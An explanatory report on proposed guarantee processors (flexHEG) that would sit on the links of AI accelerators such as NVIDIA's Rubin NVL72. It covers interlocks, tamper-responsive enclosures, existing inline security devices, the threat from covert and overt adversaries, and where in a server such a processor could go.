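# Guarantee processors on the links of AI accelerators

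## What is a guarantee processor, and what hardware would it watch?

A guarantee processor is a proposed security chip for the computers that train and run AI. It would sit beside an AI accelerator, a chip such as a GPU or TPU that does most of the arithmetic for AI, and record the code and data going in and the results coming out. It could use that record to produce signed statements that an outsider can check, for example that a company trained a certain model with less than an agreed amount of computation. Some versions could also halt work that breaks an agreed rule.

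States or companies may want assurance about each other's AI development, but an inspector who reads the code and the models also learns the secrets. A small chip whose published design every party can examine might do the inspector's job and reveal only the conclusion. These designs are called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. How well they could work depends a good deal on what data each link in an AI server carries and what data never leaves the accelerator.

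### An AI rack and its links

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the main engineering study of the idea, uses the Blackwell generation of NVIDIA's NVL72 as its example. The NVL72 is a rack of 72 accelerators sold as one system. According to NVIDIA, the successor to the Blackwell version, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is now in full production, with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs in much the same layout.

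Aubrey's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* lists two compute dies for each Rubin GPU, the pieces of silicon that hold the arithmetic circuits. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 288 GB in all, sit beside the dies and hold the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the intermediate results of the calculation. The dies and memory share one sealed package, and the wires between them run inside it, where a third party can't plug anything in.

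A server's CPU, its general-purpose processor, sends the GPUs code, commands and data over the host link. In most servers the host link is PCIe, the standard connection for plug-in cards. In the Vera Rubin rack it is NVLink-C2C, a faster connection that joins one CPU to two GPUs and lets them address their memory as a single pool, so it carries plain memory reads and writes as well as commands. Each tray holds two of these three-chip units, and 18 such trays hold the rack's 72 GPUs.

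The GPUs exchange data over scale-up links, in this case NVLink, which run from every GPU to switches in separate trays of the same rack. Data bound for another rack goes through a network interface controller (NIC) onto the scale-out network, which uses InfiniBand or Ethernet. A front-end network with its own switches connects the rack to storage and the internet. A small computer called a baseboard management controller monitors the hardware over a separate network.

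Bandwidth falls with distance from the dies. Counting both directions, NVIDIA currently specifies 19.2 terabytes per second (TB/s) between each Rubin GPU and its HBM, 3 TB/s over NVLink, and 0.45 TB/s to the network.

### One training step

A large model does not fit on one accelerator. Meta's Llama 3 has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 GB at two bytes each. That is nearly three times the HBM of a Rubin GPU, and training needs several more numbers for each weight. Developers therefore spread each copy of a model over many GPUs and run several copies on different batches of text. Meta used 16,000 GPUs for Llama 3. Training repeats one step many times, and a typical step goes roughly as follows.

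1. A batch of text, already turned into numbers, comes from storage over the front-end network to the CPU, which copies it over the host link into HBM.
2. The CPU tells the GPUs which kernels to run. A kernel is a small program for one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Its code crosses the host link when the job first loads it, and after that short launch commands are enough.
3. The compute dies read weights and data from HBM, multiply them and write the results back. GPUs that share a layer of the model swap partial results over the scale-up links. GPUs that hold later layers receive the output of earlier ones, often over the scale-out network.
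4. The calculation then runs backwards through the layers to find a gradient for each weight, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the model's error. The traffic takes the same links in reverse.
5. The copies of the model average their gradients, largely over the scale-out network. Some network switches can do the adding themselves.
6. Each GPU updates its share of the weights in HBM. Every so often the system also writes a snapshot of the weights to storage.

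Most of the traffic thus runs between the dies and the HBM and never crosses an outside link. A device on the links receives the code, commands, inputs, partial results and gradients, and must infer anything else. One accelerator's share of the work also looks much the same whatever the job. Petrie and Aarne point out that each accelerator in isolation may appear to do standard matrix multiplication, so they put great weight on the flows between accelerators. Those flows are sensitive to delay. Meta divided its model according to the speed of the links and tried to overlap communication with calculation, so a device that delayed traffic for longer than the overlap would leave expensive GPUs idle.

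### The processor, the interlock and the enclosure

The guarantee processor is the part of a flexHEG that runs the checks. It is a general-purpose processor, so that the parties can change the rules through a signed update. It needs a reliable clock, a source of random numbers and a secret key. Petrie and Aarne want it to be small and simple enough for outsiders to audit, and they want its makers to be able to publish the design without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets. Ideally it would still be fast enough to spot-check the arithmetic by repeating about 1/192 of a Blackwell GPU's work.

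Such a chip could get its information by measuring power draw or by reading HBM through direct memory access (DMA), which lets one device read another's memory without the CPU copying the data. But these readings may pass through several other components, and a sophisticated owner might forge them on the way.

An interlock removes much of that worry. It is the part of the system on the data path, so everything entering or leaving the accelerator passes through it, or at least through a buffer that the guarantee processor can read. If there is no other way in, an owner who feeds the interlock false data feeds the accelerator the same false data. The checks then rely less on the accelerator's own records of what it did, so it can remain more of a black box. Designers could put an interlock in several places, from the accelerator's own die to the NIC, and it might also encrypt outgoing data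 so that only approved accelerators can read it. However, it has to handle data as fast as the link carries it.

All of this fails if the owner can open the server and run a wire around the interlock, so a secure enclosure surrounds the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors afterwards that someone has broken in. A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors, such as a mesh of fine conductors whose resistance changes when cut, that immediately trigger the erasure of secret keys and, if the designers choose, the destruction of the accelerator. Antifuses, which are tiny circuit elements that a high voltage makes permanently conductive, could destroy the accelerator, and a chip designer could scatter thousands or millions of them through it.

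The enclosure could surround a single chip, a tray or a whole rack. Large enclosures are probably quicker to design, but accelerators break down, so a sealed rack would need spare accelerators inside it or a trusted procedure for opening it. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 and attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware.

### Observing, proving and blocking

Suppose several states agree to ban training runs above 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual additions and multiplications. A guarantee processor that only observes would count the operations on its own accelerator and record which other accelerators supplied data. The other states would learn nothing from the count unless it left the enclosure.

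To prove something, the processor signs a statement with its secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the statement came from that device and that nobody has altered it. Processors on different accelerators can pass signed receipts along with the data and add them up. The final statement might reveal only that a model took fewer than 10^26 operations, without the exact figure or any detail of the method. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, also consider the harder case of a developer who wants to show that it has *not* trained an oversized model. The developer would have to account for everything its accelerators did, until the receipts add up to the full capacity of its data centres, and any accelerator outside the scheme would leave a gap in that account.

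Blocking stops the run at the limit. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes an interlock that lets the accelerator execute only instructions the processor has marked as permitted. The processor could then withhold permission for an operation that merges results from several accelerators if the merged total would pass the limit. Cruder methods include cutting off outside communication or throttling the power supply.

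These powers make different demands on the hardware. A guarantee processor can observe traffic from beside the data path, at some risk of forgery. To provide proof, it needs a key the owner cannot extract and a complete record. It can block traffic only where the traffic has no other route, and it must keep working even when the owner wants to remove it. Blocking also gives power to whoever writes the rules. Petrie and colleagues argue in their 2025 overview that flexHEGs without enforcement would give states no coercive power they do not already have.

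### From enforced rules to verification, 2024 to 2025

The concept comes from David "davidad" Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. In the original version, every accelerator would carry a set of rules agreed between many states and enforce them by itself. The devices would be tamper-proof and free of software bugs. No authority would need to receive reports from them, or even know who owned them or where they were. The rules would also restrict future rules, so that nobody could later use the devices for surveillance.

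A short memo from August 2024, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, turned this into engineering requirements. It requires that nobody can feasibly bypass the check without permanently disabling the device, and that decision-makers can change the rules without new hardware. The memo lists an accelerator interlock among the checking chip's inputs. Under this interlock, "executable instructions must pass through the compliance processor" before they reach the accelerator. The memo also presents local checking as an alternative to chip registries, location tracking and human inspections.

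The interim report by Petrie and colleagues, dated 23 August 2024, kept automatic enforcement and set out a fuller design, which placed a separate "secure processor" between the accelerator and the outside world. The processor was a separate chip as much for convenience as on principle. In the talk *flexHEG*, published in February, Dalrymple (2025) explained that the team had planned to demonstrate the idea with an existing NVIDIA processor, and that a future accelerator could carry the secure processor as an isolated block on the same die.

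Three reports commissioned by ARIA followed in April 2025: the overview, the engineering study and a volume on international security. They renamed the secure processor the guarantee processor. More significantly, they now treated verification, in which devices prove compliance and people respond to violations, as an equal alternative to rules that the devices enforce.

Petrie and colleagues explain the change mainly by the limits of what a chip can determine. A search for software vulnerabilities is the same computation whether the searcher means to repair the flaws or exploit them. No one can yet define the safety of an advanced model precisely enough for an automatic test that its owner is trying to fool. Some information therefore has to reach people who can judge it. The original plan also needed nearly flawless hardware and software, and it is implausible that anyone could justify that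 much trust in a technology before it is widely used. Early devices would need occasional inspections, which require a register of owners and locations, and this removes much of the promised privacy. The restriction on future rules also proved awkward, because it calls for a permanent layer of firmware that is correct from the start and a formal definition of terms like "backdoor".

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, add a strategic reason to prefer verification to enforced rules. Suppose one state secretly finds a flaw that frees its own accelerators from the rules, and the rules cannot change without its signature. The other states stay bound while it pulls ahead. Under an agreement based on verification, they could drop their own restraint as soon as they detected the breach. But enforced rules also keep a state from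 leaving the agreement abruptly, and might remove the need to track most accelerators. Aarne and Petrie suggest combining the two approaches by blocking a few especially dangerous kinds of training outright and sharing test results for other powerful models.

The technical reasons look stronger than the strategic one. It is hard to infer intent from a computation, and that affects every design, whereas who gains from a secret flaw depends on who finds it and how soon the others notice.

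### Covert and overt adversaries

How strong the hardware has to be depends on who would attack it. Petrie and Aarne distinguish a covert adversary, which cheats only if it expects to escape detection, from an overt adversary, which breaks the rules openly.

A company under domestic regulation is normally a covert adversary. Fear of whistleblowers limits how many employees it can involve, although dozens took part in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Random inspections limit its tampering to changes that are hard to spot or to a few devices that it can plausibly report as lost. A state that has signed a verification treaty is also covert, because open refusal would leave nothing to verify. But it could assign hundreds of specialists to the work, and it may have had the chance to plant a weakness if it helped design the hardware. Tamper evidence can be enough in both cases, because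 the risk of discovery deters these adversaries.

A state that decides to abandon a treaty openly might assign thousands of experts to defeat the enclosure, then use their method on every accelerator it owns. A seal that only shows damage afterwards would not stop them. A scheme that relies on blocking has to survive this kind of attack, so the enclosure would have to disable the accelerator before the attackers got through.

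Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules. They knew of no public break of any of them, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. These enclosures protect cryptographic coprocessors, whereas a casing for an accelerator may have to let out 1,200 watts of heat. Petrie and Aarne think that state attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they could not estimate how much it would cost to open each device after the first. That cost matters because a thief who wants a model's weights may need to open only one accelerator, while a state that wants to escape a licensing rule might have to convert thousands or millions. A method that takes a laboratory several days per device could be practical for the thief but nearly useless to the state.

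## What existing devices inspect or block traffic in the middle of a link?

Network engineers use the term "bump in the wire" for a device that sits on a cable and handles everything that passes through it. Armies, factories and cloud companies already use several kinds, and an interlock would be another. The fast ones run at 800 Gb/s, which is enough for one network port on a current AI server. A single Rubin GPU's NVLink connection carries well over ten times as much in each direction.

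### Encryptors, firewalls and data diodes

A military IP encryptor connects a secret network to a public one. It encrypts each packet from the secret side, including the addresses, and sends the result inside a new packet addressed to a matching encryptor elsewhere. An eavesdropper learns which two encryptors are exchanging data and roughly how much. The encryptor reads the original destination address to choose a key, but it doesn't need to interpret the packet's contents. US models follow a specification called HAIPE (High Assurance Internet Protocol Encryptor) and need certification from the National Security Agency. One of them, General Dynamics' TACLANE-10G, is made for 10 Gb/s links.

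MACsec, an IEEE standard, protects one cable at a time. The port at one end encrypts each frame, the unit of data on an Ethernet link, and the port at the other end decrypts it. MACsec adds at most 32 bytes to a frame, and manufacturers build it into ordinary switches and NICs. According to Petrie and Aarne, the fastest NICs with inline encryption run at 800 Gb/s. Every switch along the route decrypts and re-encrypts the traffic, so the owner has to trust all of them.

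An inline firewall inspects traffic and can block it. The simplest kind compares the addresses in each packet's header with a list of rules. A stateful firewall also tracks which connections are open and drops packets that belong to none of them. Some firewalls reassemble the packets' contents and search them for attacks. This takes far more computation per byte and fails on encrypted contents unless the firewall has the keys.

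Inspecting a message's contents takes more work the more complicated they are. *Secure Cross-Domain Data Validation with Field Programmable Gate Arrays* (Cliche, Brock et al., 2026) describes a guard for data moving between a secret and a less secret system. It runs on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The guard accepts only well-formed JSON, a common text format for structured data. If a message is malformed, the hardware drops it, clears its buffers and raises a flag. The parser processes 24 Mb/s, on a board with 1 Gb/s links. Another experimental filter cited in the paper reached 3 Gb/s, but it inspected the contents only of packets that had already failed a header check.

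Headers are much easier because each field has a known place. An active warden is a device that overwrites header fields in which a sender could hide a message. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites one that runs on a programmable network switch at 100 Gb/s and tracks 200,000 connections at once.

A data diode is a link that physically cannot carry data backwards, typically an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. It does not inspect the data it carries. Okhravi and Sheldon (2010), in *Data Diodes in Support of Trustworthy Cyber Infrastructure*, studied diodes for industrial control systems, where a plant can send readings to an office network but nobody on that network can send commands back. Most network protocols expect acknowledgements, so software on each side has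 to imitate them, and the sender never learns whether the data arrived. The makers of one product, the XTS Diode, claim 10 Gb/s. Cliche and colleagues take that to be a laboratory maximum and doubt that it includes any content filtering.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes how one-way links might also restrict AI workloads. In its example, some chips hold a model's early layers, others hold the later layers, and data can flow only from the first group to the second. This should obstruct ordinary training, because gradients have to travel back. Inference would need only a very narrow return path for the token just chosen. Scher and Thiergart expect this to require custom network equipment and are unsure how easily an owner could fool it.

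### Cards between a server and its network

Microsoft's Catapult project put an FPGA between each server and the network. *A Cloud-Scale Acceleration Architecture* (Caulfield et al., 2016) describes a version in which one cable ran from the server's NIC to the FPGA and another from the FPGA to the rack's switch, so all the server's network traffic crossed the FPGA at 40 Gb/s. Microsoft mainly wanted to speed up web search and networking, but the FPGA could also encrypt traffic at full speed without using the CPU.

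A faulty configuration in this design could cut the server off from the network. Operators could then restart the server through a separate management connection, and the FPGA would load a configuration known to work. This is a sensible repair for Microsoft, but in a guarantee processor it would create a way around the rules unless the fallback configuration also enforced them.

Servers in Amazon's cloud reach the network and storage through Nitro cards, which Amazon designs. Customers' virtual machines run on the main CPU, while networking, disk encryption and management run on the cards. Nitro hardware also checks the server's firmware before the CPU can start. The small piece of Amazon software that remains on the CPU waits for commands from the card and never opens outside connections. A customer who breaks out of a virtual machine would therefore still have to go through the card, a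 separate computer that controls all access to the network and storage.

Petrie and Aarne take Amazon's Nitro as a model for a guarantee processor in the NIC. Nitro is probably the closest thing to an interlock in commercial use, since its cards already carry GPU traffic. Amazon rents out servers with eight H100 GPUs and 3.2 Tb/s of network bandwidth, or 400 Gb/s for each GPU. However, the cards handle only traffic that leaves the server, so NVLink traffic between the eight GPUs does not pass through them.

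Other companies sell NICs that their buyers can program. *ConnectX-8 SuperNIC* (Burstein, 2025) describes an NVIDIA card with a partly programmable data path and an 800 Gb/s hardware pipeline for remote DMA (RDMA), which is DMA between machines over the network. DYNANIC, which AI Infra Summit (2026) presents as a card for AI clusters, runs its whole packet pipeline in an FPGA at 400 Gb/s, so an operator can adopt a revised network standard without buying new hardware. A guarantee processor needs to be similarly reprogrammable, but the owner must not be able to reprogram it alone.

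### Guarding an accelerator from outside

Most server CPUs have an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU). The operating system fills in a table of the memory pages, usually 4 KB each, that a device may access, and the IOMMU checks every DMA request from the device against it. If two programs' data share a page, the IOMMU cannot let a device access one program's data while blocking access to the other's.

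Cheng, Markettos and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive CHERI Compartmentalization for Heterogeneous Accelerators*, built a finer check, CapChecker, that requires no change to the accelerator. It extends CHERI, a processor design that changes how programs use pointers. A pointer is normally just a number that gives a location in memory. In CHERI, it also carries the limits of the data it refers to and a list of permissions. A hidden tag bit marks the pointer as genuine, so programs cannot forge it.

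CapChecker sits between the accelerator and the memory controller. When the CPU starts a task, it sends CapChecker a CHERI pointer for each buffer the task may use, over a connection that the accelerator cannot reach. CapChecker stores these pointers in a 256-entry table. For each memory request, it finds the entry for that task and buffer and checks the address and type of access against the stored limits. It forwards requests that are within the limits, and blocks any others and alerts the CPU. It also clears the tag on anything the accelerator writes, so the accelerator cannot create a valid pointer.

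The team tested the checker on 19 benchmarks, each with its own small accelerator circuit. The benchmarks ran 1.4% slower on average, and most slowed by no more than 5%. One very short program took about 30% longer, going from 3,863 clock cycles to 5,020. The checker added around 15% to the circuit area.

We can infer little about GPUs from these figures, because the prototype's memory link allows one access per clock cycle, and Cheng and colleagues exclude accelerators that manage their own memory, as GPUs and TPUs do. But the design does show that any guard at an interface, including an interlock, can only enforce distinctions it can detect from outside. If an accelerator has a separate port for each buffer, CapChecker can identify which buffer a request is meant for. If all requests share one port, the driver has to write the buffer's number into the top bits of the address, and hostile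 code inside the accelerator might change those bits. That code could then reach the other buffers of its own task, though not those of other tasks.

Other researchers have put such guards in front of real GPUs. *Enabling Rack-scale Confidential Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2020) connects servers to unmodified GPUs through a PCIe switch and a small security controller. ccAI (2025) places a security controller on the PCIe link in front of unmodified accelerators from several makers. Both systems are for cloud customers who do not trust the cloud's host software with their data, so they already treat part of the operator's system as hostile. Neither system restricts what the customers compute.

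### When the owner is the adversary

The devices differ a good deal in speed and purpose, but much less in who controls them.

| Device | Who sets its rules | Whom it guards against | On a fault or failed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military IP encryptor | The agency that owns it | Eavesdroppers and forgers on the public network | Traffic stops |
| MACsec port | The network's owner | Anyone who taps or alters the cable | Traffic stops, or continues unencrypted if the owner allows it |
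| Inline firewall | The network's owner | Outsiders and infected machines | The owner chooses; some models join the two cables when they lose power |
| Data diode | The owner of the protected network | Intrusions or leaks in the blocked direction | Traffic stops, and the blocked direction stays blocked |
| Catapult FPGA | Microsoft | Eavesdroppers, when it encrypts | The server loses its network until a restart |
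| Nitro card | Amazon | Other customers and Amazon's own staff | The server loses its network and storage |
| CapChecker | The operating system and driver | Untrusted code on the accelerator | It blocks the access and alerts the CPU |

In every row, the equipment's owner, or software the owner installed, controls the device. CapChecker's security analysis assumes that the operating system, the driver and all the hardware are trustworthy, and it excludes physical attacks. Designers of a guarantee processor could not make those assumptions or ignore physical attacks. Unlike a cloud company running its own firewall, a state that wants to exceed a treaty limit has a strong reason to sabotage the device.

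The owner also controls both ends of the link. An accelerator behind the interlock and a computer outside it can cooperate, so anything the sender is free to vary can carry a message. Firewalls mostly do not address this problem. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway that does, but it would sit between a data centre and the outside world rather than beside each accelerator. The gateway is an active warden that fills the free header fields with random numbers. The owner's and the inspectors' equipment generate these numbers jointly, so neither side can choose them. The gateway also holds packets briefly, releases them on a fixed schedule and computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the contents. The inspectors receive only the hashes. A passive optical splitter gives the owner a copy of the hash stream, so the owner can check that it carries no secrets.

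On a 100 Gb/s link with a 10-millisecond buffer, the number of packets in each window could still leak about 19 bits, and their order far more, so Cankaya and colleagues would fix both. Leaks in the model's answers are harder to stop. Small rounding differences between runs leave some doubt about which token a model should have produced, and the owner could use that doubt to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. No firewall rule would catch this, because every packet is legitimate. In the worst case, 200,000 GPUs at full output could leak 40 Mb/s this way, enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in under three days. Making the arithmetic exactly repeatable could greatly reduce this rate.

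Catapult and Nitro can inspect all of a server's network traffic because every network cable goes through them, and an interlock needs the same arrangement. Microsoft and Amazon can achieve this through wiring alone, but an interlock that must work against the hardware's owner also needs an enclosure and some monitoring of the building. Even then, radio signals and power lines could carry data out, and Cankaya and colleagues leave those channels to other defences.

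The device on the path should also parse as little as possible. A working draft from June 2026, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, calls for network taps with fixed circuits that read only the packet headers and hash the rest. A separate, isolated computer would interpret random samples later. A guarantee processor cannot be that simple, since it has to follow a calculation across many accelerators and accept new rules. Petrie and Aarne get some of the same benefit by dividing the work. In the version they consider easiest to build, the guarantee processor only reads a buffer on the data path, and other hardware moves and encrypts the data. The hardware that must keep up with the link can then stay simple, while the more complicated guarantee processor works more slowly.

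How a guarantee processor fails matters more than how the older devices fail. FIPS 140 requires a cryptographic module to stop its output after a failed self-test, which suits an owner who fears leaks more than delays. A guarantee processor that let traffic through when it broke would give its owner a motive to break it, but if it stopped traffic, anyone with a hidden way to crash it could shut down a rival's data centre. Petrie and Aarne suggest having three processors from different makers vote on each decision, though they warn that adding processors may also give a saboteur more chances. For verification, the traffic could instead continue, leaving a gap in the record that the owner must explain. Frequent gaps would be suspicious, and faked gaps carry little information, which Cankaya and colleagues estimate at about 1,000 bits a day for 200,000 GPUs at normal failure rates.

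The June 2026 draft rejects the idea of a chip that both sides must trust. It notes that researchers in nuclear arms control tried for three decades to build mutually trusted electronics and succeeded only with extremely minimal chips. In its alternative, each side trusts only its own processors, and the two sides share only parts like splitters and diodes, which have no logic to corrupt. This is a serious objection to the guarantee processor, and it seems strongest for agreements between rival states. But the alternative needs continuous physical monitoring, and it detects cheating after the fact, so it would not stop a forbidden training run under way. It also has not yet been tested in hardware.

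### Has anyone built one for an AI accelerator?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a working guarantee processor that sits in the data path of a datacentre accelerator. The closest hardware, Nitro and the academic PCIe controllers, serves other purposes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 proposed mechanisms and finds that the engineering behind such proposals has mostly not been examined.

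Most prototypes built for verification take measurements from outside the link. The flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention takes high-resolution power readings. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses current sensors from the engineering firm Amodo Design on an NVIDIA H200. The recordings cover training, inference and non-AI work, including some of training hidden inside a workload declared as inference. Such sensors can give reason to suspect a job, but they cannot block it or read the data.

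Network taps are closer to an interlock, but work on them is at an early stage. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated part of their gateway in software, at about 39 Mb/s, but have not yet built it. The June 2026 draft lists an active warden in FPGA hardware as the engineering task most ready to start. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya's report on a workshop of about 40 people, describes technical demonstrations as being in their infancy. The participants discussed whether to use programmable NICs, which are easier to experiment with, or FPGAs, which are more secure. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* proposes starting with a demonstration on inference only.

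One reason to start at the network is that the inner links are much harder to reach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) judges that tapping HBM or NVLink would be very difficult. It considers taps between servers more practical, since those links run at around 100 GB/s and have more open specifications, but these taps capture less of the work.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the most concrete plan for hardware in the path. Lucid plans to install two servers, with eight H100s each, at a government-funded research institute. An FPGA management module would start before the server, check its firmware and sign power readings. A programmable NIC and a traffic shaper would monitor and restrict the network connection, and record traffic statistics instead of contents. The institute would choose how to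 attack the system without consulting Lucid, and the results would be published whatever the outcome.

That would test an in-path device against people trying to defeat it, a test that none of the verification prototypes has faced in public. But the NIC and FPGA prototypes are not due until the end of an 18-month project, and Lucid does not consider the system strong enough for a treaty. Lucid also has no method yet for scaling from 16 GPUs to 100,000. It thinks the hardest parts are the number of devices in the path and proving that each one is installed correctly.

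## Where in an AI server could the processor be placed?

Lucid plans to put its monitor in a NIC, one of at least eight places where a guarantee processor could go. The places nearest the compute dies carry the most information, but only the accelerator's designer can easily reach them.

### In the path or beside it

A device in the data path can block traffic as well as observe it, but Petrie and Aarne warn that designers may need to upgrade it whenever the links get faster.

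A device beside the path can monitor traffic through copies or readings. A tap, such as an optical splitter on a cable, provides a copy of the signal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes taps that log random samples of everything entering or leaving an accelerator. A tap cannot block traffic, but it is as hard to fool as an interlock if the cable is the only route.

Data that the processor reads from another component is less trustworthy than traffic that has to pass through the processor, because an owner might forge the readings on the way. Network traffic has to pass through a NIC, but a NIC can see the accelerator's memory only by DMA, so its record of the network is more reliable than its record of the memory.

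### Eight positions, from the die outwards

| Position | Traffic that must pass through it | Whose cooperation it needs | Can it go on chips already made? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block on the accelerator die | Potentially everything that enters or leaves the die | The accelerator's designer | No, but new firmware might give an existing on-die processor a similar role |
| Chiplet beside the die | Whichever links the designer routes through it | The accelerator's designer and the packaging firm | No |
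| Logic in the HBM stack | Reads and writes to that stack | The memory maker and the accelerator's designer | No |
| Relay on the host link | Code, commands and data from the CPU | The server maker, and NVIDIA where the link is NVLink-C2C | Yes, in PCIe servers |
| Relay or switch on the scale-up links | Data between accelerators in one server or rack | The link's owner, which is NVIDIA for NVLink | Perhaps, where the switches are separate parts |
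| Replaced or reprogrammed NIC | Data to and from other servers or racks | The data centre's operator, and the NIC's maker for new firmware | Yes |
| Card in a PCIe slot | None, as it only takes readings | The operator, and NVIDIA if its security settings block DMA | Yes |
| Management module (DC-SCM) | None of the accelerator's data | The operator and the server maker | Yes |

Putting the guarantee processor on the accelerator's die would give it the best access and protection. An attacker would have to alter signals inside the chip, which is much harder than altering them on a circuit board. The factory would also make the two together, so nobody could divert a batch of accelerators before the guarantee processors were added. A separate chip would allow such diversion. To address this, the 2024 interim report by Petrie and colleagues suggests pairing the two chips cryptographically, so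 that the accelerator cannot run without the guarantee processor.

Existing GPUs contain small processors that might serve as guarantee processors. NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 cores based on RISC-V, an open processor architecture, on each GPU. Some form the GPU System Processor, which can access the memory controllers and everything else on the chip. New firmware could therefore add some guarantees to GPUs already in use. But a GPU that checks signatures at start-up accepts only firmware signed by its manufacturer, and outsiders would struggle to confirm what a chip whose design is unpublished does with that firmware. Petrie and colleagues recommend studying these processors and encouraging companies to publish their designs.

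A chiplet's design could be published while the accelerator's stayed secret. However, space beside the compute dies is scarce because the distance between dies and memory affects delay. Logic inside the HBM would face the same constraint.

A processor in the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could take snapshots of the weights and recompute a sample of the accelerator's results. All leading accelerators use HBM, so one design might suit chips from several companies. But in April 2025 Petrie and Aarne found little or no programmable logic in HBM, though memory makers were trying to add some. An accelerator also has several HBM stacks, each holding part of the data, so the processors in them would have to combine their records.

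A relay on the host link would receive the code and commands that the CPU sends. On an H100, data for the wider network also leaves over PCIe, so a relay at the GPU's PCIe port would cover more than a NIC does and miss only NVLink traffic. The academic PCIe controllers described earlier work in roughly this position. Newer racks make this position harder to use. XPU.pub's *Nvidia GB300 board connects CPU and GPUs with NVLink* (2025) describes a design with no PCIe cable or slot between the CPU and GPUs where a third party could insert a relay.

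On the scale-up links, the switch is the natural place for the processor. NVIDIA's *Building Custom AI Infrastructure with NVLink Fusion* (2025) shows 18 switch chips in a Blackwell rack. Each GPU has 18 links and each switch chip has 72 ports, so every GPU has one link to every switch chip. If traffic spreads evenly, each switch chip handles only an eighteenth of a GPU's data, so all 18 would need a guarantee processor or a connection to a shared one. The switches can already add up values from several GPUs as they pass, so their circuits read the contents of the traffic. Google's TPUs connect in a grid instead, so they would probably need a relay at each accelerator.

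The last two positions are the easiest to reach. Petrie and Aarne note that each tray of an NVL72 has eight slots for PCIe drives, some of which may be empty, and that NVIDIA lets other companies' devices read HBM by DMA. But at the time, NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode, which protects a customer's data from the server's operator, blocked such reads.

The Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM) is a standard for a plug-in module that manages a server and handles some of its security. An operator can replace the module without replacing the motherboard. The NVL72 uses a slightly smaller version with the same electrical connections. The module already has access to power readings, might also be able to read HBM, and matters less to the accelerator's speed than a NIC does. It may therefore suit a project that expects little help from industry, if the risk of forged readings is acceptable.

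### Why Petrie and Aarne favour the NIC

Petrie and Aarne looked for something a third party could build without redesigning the accelerator, and judged the NIC the most promising part to modify.

A modern NIC already has much of what an interlock needs, including programmable processors and fast encryption. It is also simpler than a CPU, so attackers have fewer potential weaknesses to exploit. Most importantly, it is a separate part that several companies make. Amazon, for instance, fits its own NICs to its NVL72 racks. Engineers could also adapt a NIC design to other types of accelerator more easily than a design built into a particular chip, and could later reuse its circuits and code in other positions.

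Developers could install new firmware on an existing NIC, such as NVIDIA's ConnectX or Amazon's Nitro, with help from its maker. They could also design an open-source guarantee processor as a block of circuitry that manufacturers could include in future NICs. Petrie and Aarne estimate 2 to 4 person-years to study the existing options and 10 to 40 to design the block. The finished NIC would need encryption hardware for 800 or 1,600 Gb/s and a buffer from which the guarantee processor could sample passing data.

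A third party could do this engineering alone but would need operators' cooperation to deploy the result. Large cloud companies have their own systems for configuring and encrypting their networks, and Petrie and Aarne expect that replacing these systems would be possible but costly. A NIC fault can also stall a training run, so operators would want extensive testing before accepting a new NIC.

### What a NIC would miss

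Data that accelerators in the same rack exchange over NVLink never reaches a NIC. The network connection provides only about 13% of a Rubin GPU's combined NVLink and network capacity. A processor at the NIC, the position in the data path that third parties can most easily use, would therefore cover the least traffic of any position.

Replacing only the NICs between racks would also miss the commands that the CPU sends over the host link. Even the code and training data that come from outside may take another route. NVIDIA's diagrams show a separate data processing unit, a NIC with its own general-purpose processor, for the front-end network, and this route would remain unguarded.

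Petrie and Aarne hope to fill these gaps with DMA. The CPU or accelerator would notify the NIC of each operation, and the NIC would read parts of the HBM and recompute a sample of the results. But the NIC would again rely on readings. They leave open how far an owner could falsify the whole record by forging DMA while keeping the network traffic genuine. They also ask whether a processor in the HBM or on the accelerator would be much safer.

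How much it matters that the NIC misses traffic inside a rack depends on the rule. One example is a limit of 10^26 operations on a training run. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 simple operations per second. A rack of 72 chips at that speed would need about 22 years to reach the limit, and a rack of chips ten times as fast would need just over two years. A developer who wanted to finish sooner would have to use many racks, and the traffic between them would cross the NICs.

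Smaller jobs can fit inside one rack. A Rubin rack has about 20.7 TB of HBM, more than 25 times what Llama 3's weights occupy, so a company could run such a model, or train it further, without using a second rack. The NICs between racks might then carry almost nothing, and a rule about how people use or modify an existing model would need evidence from elsewhere.

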